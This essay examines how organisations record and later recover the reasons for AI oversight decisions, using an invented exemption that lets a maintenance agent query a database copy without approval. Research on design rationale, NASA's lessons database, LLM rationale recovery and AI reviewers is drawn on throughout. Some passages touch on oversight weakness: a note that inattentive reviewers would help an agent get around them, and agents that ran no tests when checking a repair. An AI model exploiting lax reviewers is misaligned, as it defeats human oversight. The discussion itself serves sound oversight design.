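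Adding a second author would address self-serving records more directly. The person who wants the exemption could write the case for it, and someone who gains nothing from it could write the case against. At the database company, the privacy officer might have needed twenty minutes to point out that another team could add tables to the copy. Junior staff would also feel less pressure, because criticising the proposal would be an assigned job rather than an act of disloyalty. The second author has to be free to disagree. If a company gives the task to the requester's own deputy, the objections will probably be too mild to be useful. These arrangements are all worth trying on serious exemptions, but nobody has tested whether they make records of AI oversight more honest.

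### Somebody who has to answer

Brandes acknowledges that a sufficient record creates neither a right to contest a decision nor a procedure for doing so. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences. A good record supplies the explanation, but the organisation still needs a forum.

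The Digital Services Act provides a way to object to a decision, separate from the statement of reasons. Platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a restriction, and users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. A company's internal exemptions usually have no comparable process. The record of an exemption might list "the responsible team" as the contact for objections, which could be the team that asked for the exemption or one that no longer exists.

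The database company would do better to name a post, such as the privacy officer, whose holder did not grant the exemption and has the authority to restore approval. That person should have to reply to challenges in writing within a set time, perhaps ten working days, and the company should keep each challenge and reply with the original record. Customers cannot challenge an exemption they don't know about, so the privacy officer may also need to raise objections on their behalf. A company of ten people may have nobody independent enough, so a board member or an outside adviser could take the role.

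The company also has to decide what the agent may do while a challenge is open. In one of Brandes's invented records, the owner of the rights to a photograph can have its publication suspended until the dispute ends. If any complaint could suspend any exemption, one stubborn colleague could stop the agent's work. A reasonable compromise would be to suspend an exemption only when someone presents evidence that one of its stated conditions has failed, and only for the part affected. An employee who found customer names in two tables could then have the approval requirement restored for those tables the same day, while the agent kept querying the rest.

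## Whether successors look for reasons and find them

A privacy officer answering a challenge to the database exemption will want to know why the company granted it, and so will an engineer who wants to extend it to a second database. Even a good explanation won't help them if they never open the file. Every written format, from a full map of the debate to a comment beside a setting, works only if a reader completes five steps.

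| Step | How a successor at the database company could fail |
|---|---|
| Suspect that a reason exists | Assumes that running without approval is simply how the agent works |
| Know where to look | Searches the settings file, although the team kept its decision records in a wiki |
| Find the record | Searches the wiki for "exemption", but the page is called "Query review workload" |
| Get an answer | Learns that reviewers approved nearly every query, but not that the lack of personal data mattered |
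| Trust the answer | Sees a three-year-old page with no owner and disregards it |

In *Design rationale* (2006), John Horner and Michael Atwood ask why papers describing systems for recording reasons far outnumber papers describing successes with them. They sort the obstacles into five groups: the limits of human thinking, failures to capture a reason, failures to retrieve it, difficulty applying it to a new problem, and pressures within the organisation. Better templates and notations mainly help with capture, but most of the failures in the table happen after somebody has written the record.

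Small losses at each step add up. Suppose half of all successors suspect that a reason exists, records answer 41% of questions, as in Laurent Karsenty's test, and 80% of successors get past each of the other three steps. About one successor in ten would then end up with an answer they trusted (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.41 × 0.8). Doubling the share of questions the records answer would raise this to about one in five. Leaving the records alone but raising each of the first three steps to 95% would raise it to 28%. Apart from the 41%, these figures are invented. Researchers have studied the steps separately and in different professions, so nobody can supply real figures for a single organisation.

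Records also save less time if successors don't open them. In the earlier example, 40 well-chosen records took 20 hours to write and saved about 39 hours. If successors open only half of the records they need, the saving falls to about 20 hours, roughly the time spent writing them.

### How often people ask for reasons

In 1993, James Herbsleb and Eiji Kuwana published an analysis of the questions that software designers in three organisations asked in design meetings. Most questions were about requirements, particularly what the software was supposed to do. The designers seldom asked for the reasons behind a design decision. Taken alone, this suggests that few people have questions that a record of reasons would answer.

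Studies of programmers at work suggest otherwise. In *Maintaining mental models* (2006), LaToza, Venolia and DeLine drew on two surveys and eleven interviews and found that developers put great effort into recovering knowledge their colleagues had never written down. About two-thirds of the developers surveyed said that understanding the rationale behind a piece of code was a serious problem. In 2007, Ko, DeLine and Venolia reported on 17 developers at a large software company, having watched each for 90 minutes. Among the questions these developers most often had to put off was why code had been written in a particular way. In 2010, LaToza and Myers published 371 hard-to-answer questions collected from 179 developers. The most common kinds concerned what code was meant to do and why it was done that way.

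These findings are compatible, because a question can be both rare and hard to answer. Developers in Ko's study most often wanted to know what had happened to their code and what their colleagues were doing, and they could usually find out. Suppose an oversight team asks 210 questions in a month, 10 of them about reasons. If 2% of the other 200 questions and 60% of the 10 about reasons go unanswered, that leaves 4 and 6 unanswered, respectively. Reasons would then account for about 5% of all questions and 60% of the unanswered ones.

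The setting matters too. People in a design meeting are often discussing decisions that they or someone else in the room made recently. A programmer changing old code can see what it does but usually can't see what its author was worried about. An oversight team would therefore learn more about the value of its records by watching someone try to change an exemption that another team had granted than by counting how often someone asks "why?" in its weekly meeting, which would reveal little.

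Even the programmers had an advantage over the successor to an exemption, because their work forced them to ask the question. Horner and Atwood cite Donald Schön's observation that designers reflect most when something breaks down or surprises them. An exemption that works without incident therefore gives its successor little reason to reflect. These researchers all recorded questions that people asked or remembered finding hard, so their methods would miss questions that people should have thought of but didn't. Most successors to an exemption probably fail at the first step, which also has the least direct evidence.

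### Colleagues before files

People who want a reason tend to ask someone. The developers LaToza and colleagues studied explored the code and interrupted their teammates, then kept what they learned only in memory, so the next person with the same question had to start again. The developers in Ko's study often had to put off a task because the only person who knew the answer was unavailable.

Asking a colleague is sensible while the colleague is still there. A colleague can work out what the questioner needs, which is difficult for someone searching a file. Horner and Atwood point out that people with a problem may know only that they don't understand something, without being able to say what information would help. But if a team has always relied on asking, its members may not know where the written records are when the last person who remembers the reasons leaves.

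The habit also makes it easy to choose what to write down. When a reviewer telephones a former colleague and learns why an exemption exists, the reviewer could spend two minutes adding the answer to the record. The entry should include the date and the colleague's name, and label the answer as a recollection. Nobody has to predict whether successors will need that reason, because one already has.

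### NASA's lessons database

NASA's Lessons Learned Information System is a rare example of a large collection of records that can be followed over many years. It went online in 1994 so that managers could learn from earlier projects. After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, members of Congress asked their audit office, the GAO, whether the agency was applying what it already knew. For its *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), GAO surveyed all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers, and 60% replied.

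Of the managers who replied, 27% had not heard of the database before the survey. About 45% said they had searched for a lesson at least once in the previous two years, and 17.5% had applied a lesson they found there. Even if everyone who applied a lesson had searched in those two years, fewer than two in five searchers had applied one. In the same period, 23% had contributed a lesson, 43% had not, and most of the others did not know whether they had.

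GAO's *NASA* (2002), a fuller report that drew on the same survey, explains where the searches went wrong. The database held more than 900 lessons on a wide range of topics, and managers complained that searches returned too much irrelevant material. One official said one project had taken about two weeks to review the lessons. Of the managers surveyed, 58% said NASA's systems did not let them retrieve the right lesson at the right time, and 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. Managers learned mainly from engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues, and their first choice for improving matters was mentoring.

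NASA then improved the search function and accepted lessons in more formats. A decade later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 projects launched since 2005. Sixteen (57%) had used the database, but only six called it useful. One manager had found nothing helpful but added that "we were able to say that we had checked this box". Twelve (43%) had contributed lessons. These figures do not show that use had grown since 2001, even though the shares are higher, because the review asked a smaller group about the whole life of a project.

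Managers who avoided the database called it outdated, hard to use or irrelevant to projects as unusual as theirs. Those who contributed nothing mentioned tight budgets and schedules, and only 10 of the 28 knew that NASA required them to contribute. The agency had also weakened its rules in 2007, letting managers wait until a project closed to submit lessons instead of requiring them throughout, for example at major milestones. The NASA Office of Inspector General warned that if the first manager had recorded nothing, a replacement who took over years later was unlikely to identify the early lessons.

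More funding did not visibly lead to more lessons. Between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, although some of that money paid for agency-wide knowledge sharing. Both had fully followed NASA's required process. The laboratory also ran its own lessons process for all its projects, which may explain why its staff kept writing lessons. However, the auditors did not measure how often anyone applied them.

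After the audit, NASA agreed to appoint a chief knowledge officer and write an agency-wide strategy. The chief engineer defended the database, which cost about $750,000 a year, by citing its monthly usage figures, but the auditors remained sceptical. Counts of visits or searches cannot settle that disagreement, because they would rise whether a manager used the database only to meet a requirement or learned something from it that prevented a failure.

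The database is still the agency's main way to share lessons, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned*, an undated page on its website. Staff now also spread lessons through courses and articles, and apply them by changing checklists, handbooks and formal policy. A manager who follows a revised checklist benefits from the lesson without searching for it. But the next manager may inherit an instruction without its reason, unless the checklist refers back to the lesson. In 2012, six of NASA's ten centres did not cross-reference their lessons to engineering standards.

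An oversight team would have an easier task than NASA in one respect. A NASA manager has to judge whether a lesson from someone else's spacecraft applies, whereas the record of the database exemption is about the same setting the successor is looking at. A link from the setting to its record would also spare the successor most of the searching. Without such links, a few hundred decision records in a shared folder would probably draw many of the complaints that NASA's managers made.

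### Medical notes that nobody opened

Hospital computers record who opens each note, so their logs don't depend on memory as surveys do. George Hripcsak and colleagues used such logs at a large American teaching hospital in a study published in 2011. Other users never opened 16% of the notes written by senior doctors, 8% of those by junior doctors and 38% of those by nurses. Overall, 16% of notes had no reader at all. Viewing fell quickly as notes aged, but staff still opened a few after two years.

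Most notes were read, and the unread ones weren't necessarily a waste, since hospitals also keep notes for legal reasons and billing. But the readers had a patient to treat and knew exactly where the notes were, so a much larger share of decision records may go unread. The occasional reading of notes after two years is a better guide to how people might use decision records. A company that deleted every record nobody had opened within a year of its creation could lose the few it later needed.

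A successor who opens a record may not read all of it. In 2014, Brown and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten hospital doctors as each read three electronic notes and then gave a simulated handover. The doctors spent most time on the section with the assessment and plan, and skimmed the lists of medicines, vital signs and laboratory results. Only 9% of what they said in the handovers came from outside the assessment and plan. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that the condition about personal data should go in the part of a record that states the decision, because even a successor who opened the page might miss it in the third paragraph of the background.

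### Records without the answer

In a 1996 study, Karsenty gave six designers documents that explained an earlier mechanical design and the reasons for it, and analysed the 168 questions they asked while assessing the design. Questions about reasons were by far the most common kind.

Later researchers differ in how they describe his main result. Horner and Atwood say that the documents answered 41% of the questions about reasons, and Burge reads the study the same way. Sutcliffe and Ryan say that the documents answered 41% of all the designers' questions, and that the rest included questions about the design's interfaces and how it worked. If Sutcliffe and Ryan are right, some of the unanswered questions were ones that a record of reasons would not normally cover. Either way, a single design task with six people gives only a rough idea of how often records fail.

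Karsenty found several reasons for the failures, and each could affect the database exemption. Sometimes the analyst who prepared the documents had left out a question, an option or a criterion, just as the company might forget to mention that it had considered exempting only listed tables. Sometimes the method was inadequate, as when a template has no field for the conditions a decision depends on. Readers also did not understand some of what they read. For instance, a successor who finds two copies of the main database may not know which one "the copy" refers to.

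People leave out some kinds of reasons more than others. *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) asked software designers and architects about nine kinds of reasons and analysed 81 valid responses. For six of these kinds, the table gives the share of respondents who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, first for importance and then for how often they documented them.

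| Kind of reason | Important | Often documented |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the design | 88% | 83% |
| Assumptions | 74% | 79% |
| Benefits | 90% | 69% |
| Trade-offs between alternatives | 64% | 49% |
| Certainty that the design would work | 85% | 47% |
| Weaknesses | 62% | 36% |

Weaknesses came last of all nine. Tang and colleagues suspect that designers tend to report good news, although 60% of respondents blamed a lack of time or money for gaps in their documentation. Some added that they feared starting a long cycle of design review. About 43% often documented the options they had discarded, and 36% seldom or never did. Yet 63% said they documented their reasons completely. People can evidently believe a record is complete when it omits the doubts a successor would most want to know about.

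The high figure for assumptions is encouraging, but it comes from experienced designers describing their own habits. Most were in Australasia and Asia, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts. The survey also doesn't show whether a stranger could have understood what they wrote.

### Notes that only their writer can follow

M. Lynne Markus's theory of knowledge reuse, published in 2001, helps to explain why strangers struggle. She distinguishes four kinds of people who reuse what others have recorded. Applied to the database exemption, they would be:

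- **People who produced the knowledge together**, such as the reviewers who granted the exemption and return to it a year later.
- **People who do similar work elsewhere**, such as reviewers of another team's agent who want to grant a similar exemption.
- **Novices looking for expertise**, such as a new reviewer who has never assessed a database query.
- **People who search old records for a new purpose**, such as an investigator who wants to know whether tired reviewers contributed to several incidents.

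A reviewer of another agent needs more explanation than the reviewer who wrote the note, and an investigator needs more still. For example, a reviewer might write, "Read-only fine per Tuesday, revisit if DB team changes anything." Two months later, that reviewer would still know which database the note referred to, what the group had agreed on Tuesday and which changes mattered. A reviewer of another agent might guess some of this, but an investigator would have little chance of doing so.

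People leave out whatever they expect the reader to know, which is nearly everything when they write for themselves. Rewriting a note for strangers takes time and mostly benefits somebody else, so Markus thought organisations might need intermediaries to do it. At the database company, a colleague from another team could spend ten minutes reading a draft and marking every phrase they did not understand. Markus based her theory on earlier research rather than an experiment of her own, so it is an inference that this remedy would help with oversight records.

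### Whether readers trust the answer

Researchers have studied this last step least. One NASA manager told GAO "I find many of these tools to be suspect" and said this would not change until the agency frankly admitted what had and hadn't worked. Others said people avoided sharing failures because they feared for their reputations. Readers who know that their colleagues hide mistakes have good reason to doubt records that describe only successes.

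People may also doubt a record because it is old, but they don't necessarily reject it. In 2002, Andrew Forward and Timothy Lethbridge reported that the software professionals they surveyed thought a document could be relevant even if it was out of date. That seems especially true of recorded reasons. A three-year-old description of the database copy may be false today but still accurately explain why the company granted the exemption.

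A successor can also trust a record too much. Horner and Atwood warn that readers may draw wrong conclusions from an incomplete record. For example, a successor may take a page that lists no objections as proof that nobody objected.

Readers don't have to trust a record as much if they can check it themselves. The successor can't easily verify that the original reviewers were short of time, but can find out within an hour whether the copy holds personal data today. If the record names a testable condition and links to the evidence behind it, even a sceptical reader can test the condition and act on the result without knowing or trusting the record's author.

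### What goes with reuse

Records can help people who already have them. In an experiment published in 2000, Lars Bratthall, Enrico Johansson and Björn Regnell asked 17 people from industry and universities to work out what would have to change in two complex software systems. For one system, participants who had a document explaining the design were faster and more accurate. For the other, the results were inconclusive. The researchers had written the explanation retrospectively and given it directly to the participants, so the experiment did not test whether people would suspect that an explanation existed, search for it or find it.

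The way a record is presented also has a measured effect. The trainee engineers at Cambridge found information faster in charts than in ordinary reports, and the hospital doctors concentrated on one section of each note. NASA's experience and the hospital logs are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody was randomly assigned a better database or a newer note. But they show that an organisation can require records, pay for them and store them for years while many of the intended readers get little from them.

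The case for other features rests only on plausible inference. A link beside the setting and a title in the words a stranger would search for should help with the first three steps. A condition stated at the top and a draft that an outsider has read should help with the fourth. All of these are easy enough to try without waiting for better evidence.

A company can test its records by choosing ten exemptions at random, all at least a year old, and asking someone who had no part in them to explain why each exists and what would make it unsafe. At 15 minutes each, this would take two and a half hours. An observer would note the step at which any attempt failed, and someone who remembers the decisions could check the answers. If seven of the ten searches end before anyone opens a record, the company should improve links and titles before it redesigns its template. This exercise can't test the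 first step, whether people think to look for a reason, because anyone asked for a reason already knows that one exists. To test that, the company could ask a few other employees to make a small change near an exemption and see whether they look for its reason before they start.

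## Whether AI can recover reasons nobody wrote down

Staff often don't write reasons down, and successors often don't look for the ones that exist. People who hold the newest view would therefore ask staff to write much less. The organisation would keep the meeting transcripts, messages and logs that its work already produces, and a language model would search them whenever somebody asked for the reason behind a decision.

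### The case for keeping everything and writing little

This would solve Grudin's problem, because nobody would have to do extra work for an unknown successor. Staff also wouldn't have to guess which of 400 decisions will matter, since the archive would cover them all. A successor could ask about "the exemption" and get an answer from a page called "Query review workload". People might also have been more candid in the archive than in a finished record, because they didn't yet know how the decision would turn out. Software could also show the reason automatically when an engineer starts to edit the setting.

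*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a focus group of 22 software architecture practitioners and researchers at a conference in July. Drafting architecture decision records was among the most common and least controversial uses of AI they mentioned, but they wanted people to judge the rationale. They also agreed that people must make the decisions, answer for them and write the rules that constrain AI agents. One participant described a rules document that AI may read but not edit. These are the opinions of volunteers, mostly academics, and the session did not test whether people judge reasons better than models do.

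How much a model can recover depends on what records people left. If somebody gave the reason in a message, the model only has to find it. If people argued in a recorded meeting, it has to summarise the argument. If nobody stated the reason, it can only infer one.

### Finding a reason that somebody stated

The reason for a change may be written down, but far from the change itself. OkHttp's developers, who make a program for sending web requests, once labelled a change "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN helps two computers agree on a protocol). People had described the reason, a bug that could crash apps on some Android phones, in a code comment and two discussion threads.

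Sun, Saha and colleagues examined 63 code changes in five open-source projects for *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026). They read the linked messages, discussions and comments, and found the goal of the change for 61 of them, the need behind it for 34, rejected alternatives for nine, and constraints for none. They then built Argus, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to pick out and summarise relevant sentences, and tested it on 50 of the changes.

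| What the sentence expresses | Relevant sentences that Argus found | Sentences Argus picked that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the change | 95% | 77% |
| Need for the change | 91% | 39% |
| Rejected alternatives | 80% | 15% |

Argus missed little but included a lot that did not belong. Nine of its 33 summaries of the need for a change and nine of its 14 summaries of rejected alternatives described something nobody had recorded. In one discussion, Argus listed a suggested workaround as a rejected alternative although, according to the next sentence, the app already used it. Twelve programmers found the summaries useful for understanding unfamiliar code, but someone who doesn't know a project's history can't easily spot a false one.

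### Summarising a recorded debate

da Silva and Gama (2026), in *GADR*, drafted records from the transcripts of five real meetings, four held by student teams and one by senior researchers. Their system used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the decisions, criticise its own list and write each decision up in Nygard's format. Four senior architects separately listed the decisions they saw in the transcripts, and the drafts covered most of them.

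A simpler method, which gave the model a whole transcript and a single instruction, sometimes recorded passing comments as decisions. The full system was more consistent, but it also used records from other projects to enrich its drafts. It wrote that one team's game had to support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users, although nobody had said so in the meeting and the figures came from an unrelated project.

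Similar mistakes could be dangerous in an oversight record. Suppose somebody at the database company had remarked that the team could check a sample of queries later. If a draft recorded this remark as an accepted plan, a successor would think there was a second safeguard when there was none.

People who attended the meeting can correct such mistakes if they read the draft that week, which is a good reason to have the model write it straight away rather than three years later. If checking the draft takes five minutes, the record saves time overall when the chance of someone reopening the decision is above about 3%. For a record that takes ten minutes to write, the threshold is 7%. However, people may approve drafts without reading them, which van Heesch and colleagues call "fly-by approval" and compare to dismissing cookie banners.

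### Inferring a reason that nobody stated

In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026), Karan, Dhar and colleagues gave four models the code changes and commit messages behind 30 decisions, then compared the models' descriptions of those decisions with descriptions the developers had given elsewhere. Every model scored above 0.81 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.847 when it also saw examples of earlier decisions.

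Those scores overstate how good the results were. One of the researchers read all 60 of Gemini's texts and found that many said what had changed but not why. In one case, Gemini listed the parts of the program involved but missed the performance problem that had prompted the change. The examples made its texts shorter but did not supply the missing reasons. Leaving the reason out is at least a safe failure, because a successor can see that it is missing.

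A larger experiment gave models even less information. Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (2026), in *Context Matters*, took more than 4,500 ADRs from 750 repositories and asked four models to write each record from its title alone, or from its title and some of the project's earlier records. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap between the generated and original texts on a scale from 0 to 1.

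| Model | Title only | With the first three records | With the latest three | With the three most similar | With all earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Three to five recent records helped about as much as the whole history, and they made more difference than the choice of model. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure similarity to the human-written text. A false reason written in the team's usual style and vocabulary could score well.

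Models can also generate many good reasons that nobody gave. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models on justifying the decisions in 100 online discussions. The models produced 63–72% of the arguments that human experts had given, but only about 27% of the models' arguments matched an expert's. Most of the others were helpful, and very few were potentially misleading. Those extra arguments are useful to someone making a new decision, but a successor who wants to know why people made an old one would have to pick out the actual reasons from a much longer list of sensible ones.

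All these models are weaker than the best ones now available, which would probably find and summarise reasons more accurately, but no model, however accurate, can find a reason in material that doesn't contain it.

### Why a plausible reason may be the wrong one

Suppose the database company's archive shows that reviewers approved almost every query, that the queries were read-only, and that the company then granted the exemption. Managers could have granted it because they believed the queries were harmless or because they had too few reviewers, and the archive would look the same either way. A model's explanation would probably be that the queries were harmless, and nothing in the logs would contradict it.

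Probability theory shows how much the archive can help:

*odds after reading the archive = odds before reading it × (chance of this archive if harmlessness was the reason ÷ chance of this archive if the shortage was the reason)*

If both reasons would have left the same archive, the fraction equals 1 and reading the archive doesn't help the model tell them apart. The model can only go by which reason is more common. If harmlessness is the real reason for 70% of such exemptions and a shortage for the rest, a model that always answers "harmless" will be right 70% of the time. Its wrong answers will be just as convincing as its right ones, and a successor who trusts a wrong answer may restore full approval without realising there are too few reviewers to do it.

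*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, objects that "a retrievable statement of reasoning is not retrievable reasoning". A record written by a person can also be false, but someone who took part in the decision at least had a chance to know the reason. Better logging does not remove the problem. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered an entry without showing what the entry establishes.

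Supporters of AI recovery can reply that the model should show its evidence and admit when it has none. For the database exemption, its answer might look like this:

Two days before the change, the security manager wrote in the team chat, "These are read-only and there's no personal data in there." A shortage of reviewers may have been another reason, but this is an inference: two people complained about their workload that month, and neither mentioned the exemption. No reason was found for why the team did not choose to review a sample of queries.

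Software can check that the quotation appears in the source, and a successor can check that it predates the decision. "No reason found" should be a common answer, because Sun and colleagues found no stated need for 29 of their 63 changes. A successor can still misread a quotation. The workaround in the OkHttp discussion was a real suggestion, and only the following sentence showed that it was not a rejected alternative, so each quotation should link to the surrounding conversation. A genuine quotation can also be a pretext, as the dispute over the US census showed. The reply is therefore strong for stated reasons and weaker for summaries. Inferred reasons remain guesses, although the successor knows that they are guesses.

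### AI agents as readers

AI agents also read decision records. Participants in the July focus group said that ADRs now serve as a memory for agents, which otherwise retain little between sessions. *Lore* proposes storing constraints and rejected options in commit messages for later agents to read.

Experiments have had mixed results on how much written guidance helps. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily have been chance. Files written by models did not help and raised costs by 20–23%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) likewise found no clear effect in 288 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agents lacked the skill to write the code, which no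 instruction file could supply.

Guidance helped more when researchers measured whether agents followed a team's own rules. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026), compliance with a team's product decisions rose by 49 percentage points when the agent could consult them. The gain came mostly from decisions the agent could not have discovered from the code. The test had only eight tasks, and the agent also got help with planning. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), written guidance raised an agent's score for respecting design constraints from 3 to 8, although an automated check showed a much smaller improvement, from 96.8% to 100%. The agent met every functional requirement even without the guidance.

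These results are fairly consistent with each other. An agent can often work out from the code how a program runs, but not that a company has decided to keep the agent away from certain tables. Most oversight rules are decisions of this sort, so agents probably need them in writing. None of these experiments tested whether an agent follows a rule better when it also knows the reason.

Outdated guidance can be worse than none. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose between a better and a worse way of writing code. They chose the better way every time when a written standard recommended it, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse way.

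Mehtiyev's own team studied three real, outdated instructions over 732 runs. Agents used an obsolete test command in 78 of 80 runs and an obsolete procedure in about two-thirds, but never went to an obsolete file location, because their tasks didn't require it. They still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but in 19 of 40 runs with the obsolete command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair ran no tests. The agents worked around such problems and none corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would meet the same error. Similarly, if the statement "the copy holds no personal data" were false, an agent could read it and finish its work without anyone noticing.

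*Codified Context* (2026), a practitioner's account of a large project, describes software that partly remedies this by warning the agent at the start of a session if code has changed but its description has not. An oversight team should also consider which parts of a record its agents may read. The condition about personal data would help the database agent behave properly, but a note that reviewers may have stopped reading its requests would be most useful to an agent trying to get around them.

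### When a newer model replaces an AI reviewer

Some companies now have an AI model approve or block an agent's actions. Replacing that model with a newer one is a form of staff turnover, even if the written instructions stay the same. The old model may have treated borderline requests in a consistent way that nobody wrote down.

The Argus study shows that instructions tuned for one model can produce quite different judgments from another. Sun and colleagues ran the same instructions on o4-mini and two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three correctly labelled almost the same number of sentences (164 to 167), but o4-mini made 155 false identifications, GPT-5.2 made 224 and Gemini 3 Flash made 402. Rewriting the instructions for each newer model cut false identifications to 146 for GPT-5.2 and 339 for Gemini 3 Flash. This evidence is indirect because the task was to find reasons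 in text, so the figures don't measure how often a new reviewer would wrongly approve an action.

A company can prepare for replacing an AI reviewer more thoroughly than for a person's departure. It can save 200 past requests, including difficult ones, with the old model's verdicts and the verdicts people consider correct. The new model judges the same requests, and people examine every disagreement before the switch. If the old model is still available, the company can also run it on new cases. Asking it to explain an old verdict is less reliable, because it will write a new explanation, which may not describe what produced the verdict. Any exemption the company granted because the old reviewer performed well should name that model and version, so that replacing it triggers a review.

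### What it costs to keep everything

A team that meets for five hours a week produces about 750 hours of recordings in three years. Perhaps twenty minutes of them concern the database exemption. The rest may include remarks about colleagues' health, complaints about managers and customers' personal details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and the chance that a successor will have a question is probably a weak justification for keeping every recording. The recordings could also be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

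People may speak less freely if anyone can later ask a model who objected and why. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes recording each important decision at AI developers before anyone acts on it. A supervisor could see the names of those who challenged the decision, but the public could not, so that junior staff can object safely. A company-wide search tool could undo that protection unless it has the same access limits.

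A company could reduce these drawbacks by keeping only the relevant extracts. Soon after a meeting, a model would draft the record and attach the passages it used, and the participants would correct it. The company could delete the rest of the recording after a few months. Somebody must again decide what matters, which removes the main attraction of the original idea, but five minutes of checking is much less work than writing a record from scratch.

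### A test with sealed reasons

Nobody has tested whether AI can recover the reasons for oversight decisions years later. The study by Karan and colleagues comes closest, but it covered only 30 decisions, which the researchers chose partly because the developers had described them clearly. The models may also have seen those descriptions in training.

A better test would begin when people make the decision. Each participant would privately write down the reasons, the rejected options, the conditions and any doubts, and an outside auditor would keep these notes sealed. Two years later, a model would reconstruct the reasons without seeing them, and judges would compare the results without knowing which method had produced each one. The test needs three versions:

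| What the model receives | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| The setting alone | How often it can guess the reason |
| The setting and the archive | How much the archive adds |
| The setting and a one-page record | Whether writing still works better |

If the model recovered 60% of the reasons from the setting alone and 65% with the archive, most of its apparent success would be guesswork. The judges should also count the reasons it invented and the times it correctly answered "no reason found". With 100 decisions, the margin of error on each percentage would be up to about ten points, so a small company would need to pool its results with others.

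The sealed notes should also record the managers' answers to a few hypothetical questions. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* recommends judging a record by intervention and comparison, never by inspection alone. At the database company, the auditor could ask, "Would you still have granted the exemption with two more reviewers?" The managers would say yes if they had granted it because they thought the queries harmless, and no if they had granted it because they were short of staff. A reconstruction that gives the true reason should predict their answer, even where the logs fit both explanations.

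The notes would be imperfect evidence, because people can misjudge their own motives, and writing the notes may make them discuss the decision more carefully than usual. Asking several participants separately, and without warning, would help. A company that doesn't want to wait two years could hide some of its existing decision records from a model and ask it to reconstruct them from old messages. This test would probably overstate the model's ability, since people tend to record the decisions they discussed most. But if the model did badly even on those, the company would have good reason to keep writing its own records.

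## One oversight decision followed through five years

How much the form of a record matters becomes clearer once people, models and data start to change. Everything about the database company below is invented, including the names, dates and numbers. In March of year 1, the security manager, R. Osei, exempts the maintenance agent's read-only queries from approval and writes this record the same day:

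> **Oversight record 7: Queries to the database copy without approval**
>
> **Decision and scope:** From 3 March, year 1, the maintenance agent may run read-only queries on the copy of the main database without a person's approval. R. Osei, security manager, made this decision.
>
> **Valid only while:** (1) The copy holds no personal data. The privacy team scans it every Sunday, and queries to any table it flags need approval again. (2) The agent's account cannot alter data.
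>
> **Reason:** Reviewers have too little time for riskier requests. With two more reviewers, we would have kept the approval requirement.
>
> **Evidence:** From 1 December to 28 February, with the agent on model A, reviewers approved 2,914 of 2,931 queries (99.4%). Nobody checked whether they were reading them. On 1 March, none of the copy's 46 tables held personal data.
>
> **Rejected:** We could have exempted only listed tables, but someone would have had to maintain the list. We had no time to review a sample of queries afterwards.
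>
> **Strongest objection:** The privacy officer objected that the database team can add tables without asking us. We rely on the Sunday scan and a note in the script that loads tables to address this.
>
> **Does not permit:** The exemption does not cover queries to other databases or queries by other agents. We have not judged large extractions to be safe.
>
> **Owner:** Security manager
>
> **Review by:** 1 March, year 2, or when the agent's model or tools change. If nobody renews the exemption, all queries need approval again.
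>
> **Challenge:** Anyone can challenge this decision by writing to the privacy officer, who can restore the approval requirement and must reply within ten working days.

Osei put the conditions near the top because readers may skim the rest, as the hospital doctors did with their notes. The remark about two more reviewers helps a successor distinguish the real reason from the more respectable one, that the queries were harmless. Writing the record on the same day also matters. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after its decision (users can change this limit), but it would not catch a false date.

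### What supports each field

The fields cover most of the ten questions in Brandes's test for outsiders. The table lists one earlier finding that supports each field and shows where the argument goes beyond the evidence.

| Field | Finding behind it | What is only inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and scope | Hu and colleagues found 59 silenced code warnings that later hid at least 184 others | That a written scope would have prevented this |
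| Facts that must stay true | Students in Falessi and colleagues' experiment valued assumptions more when checking a design than when looking for gaps in the designer's knowledge | That successors to an exemption would do the same |
| Reason | About two-thirds of the developers LaToza and colleagues surveyed had serious trouble understanding the reasons behind code | That oversight staff have the same trouble |
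| Evidence, with dates | Half of the web addresses in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the original material | That a company's internal links decay as badly |
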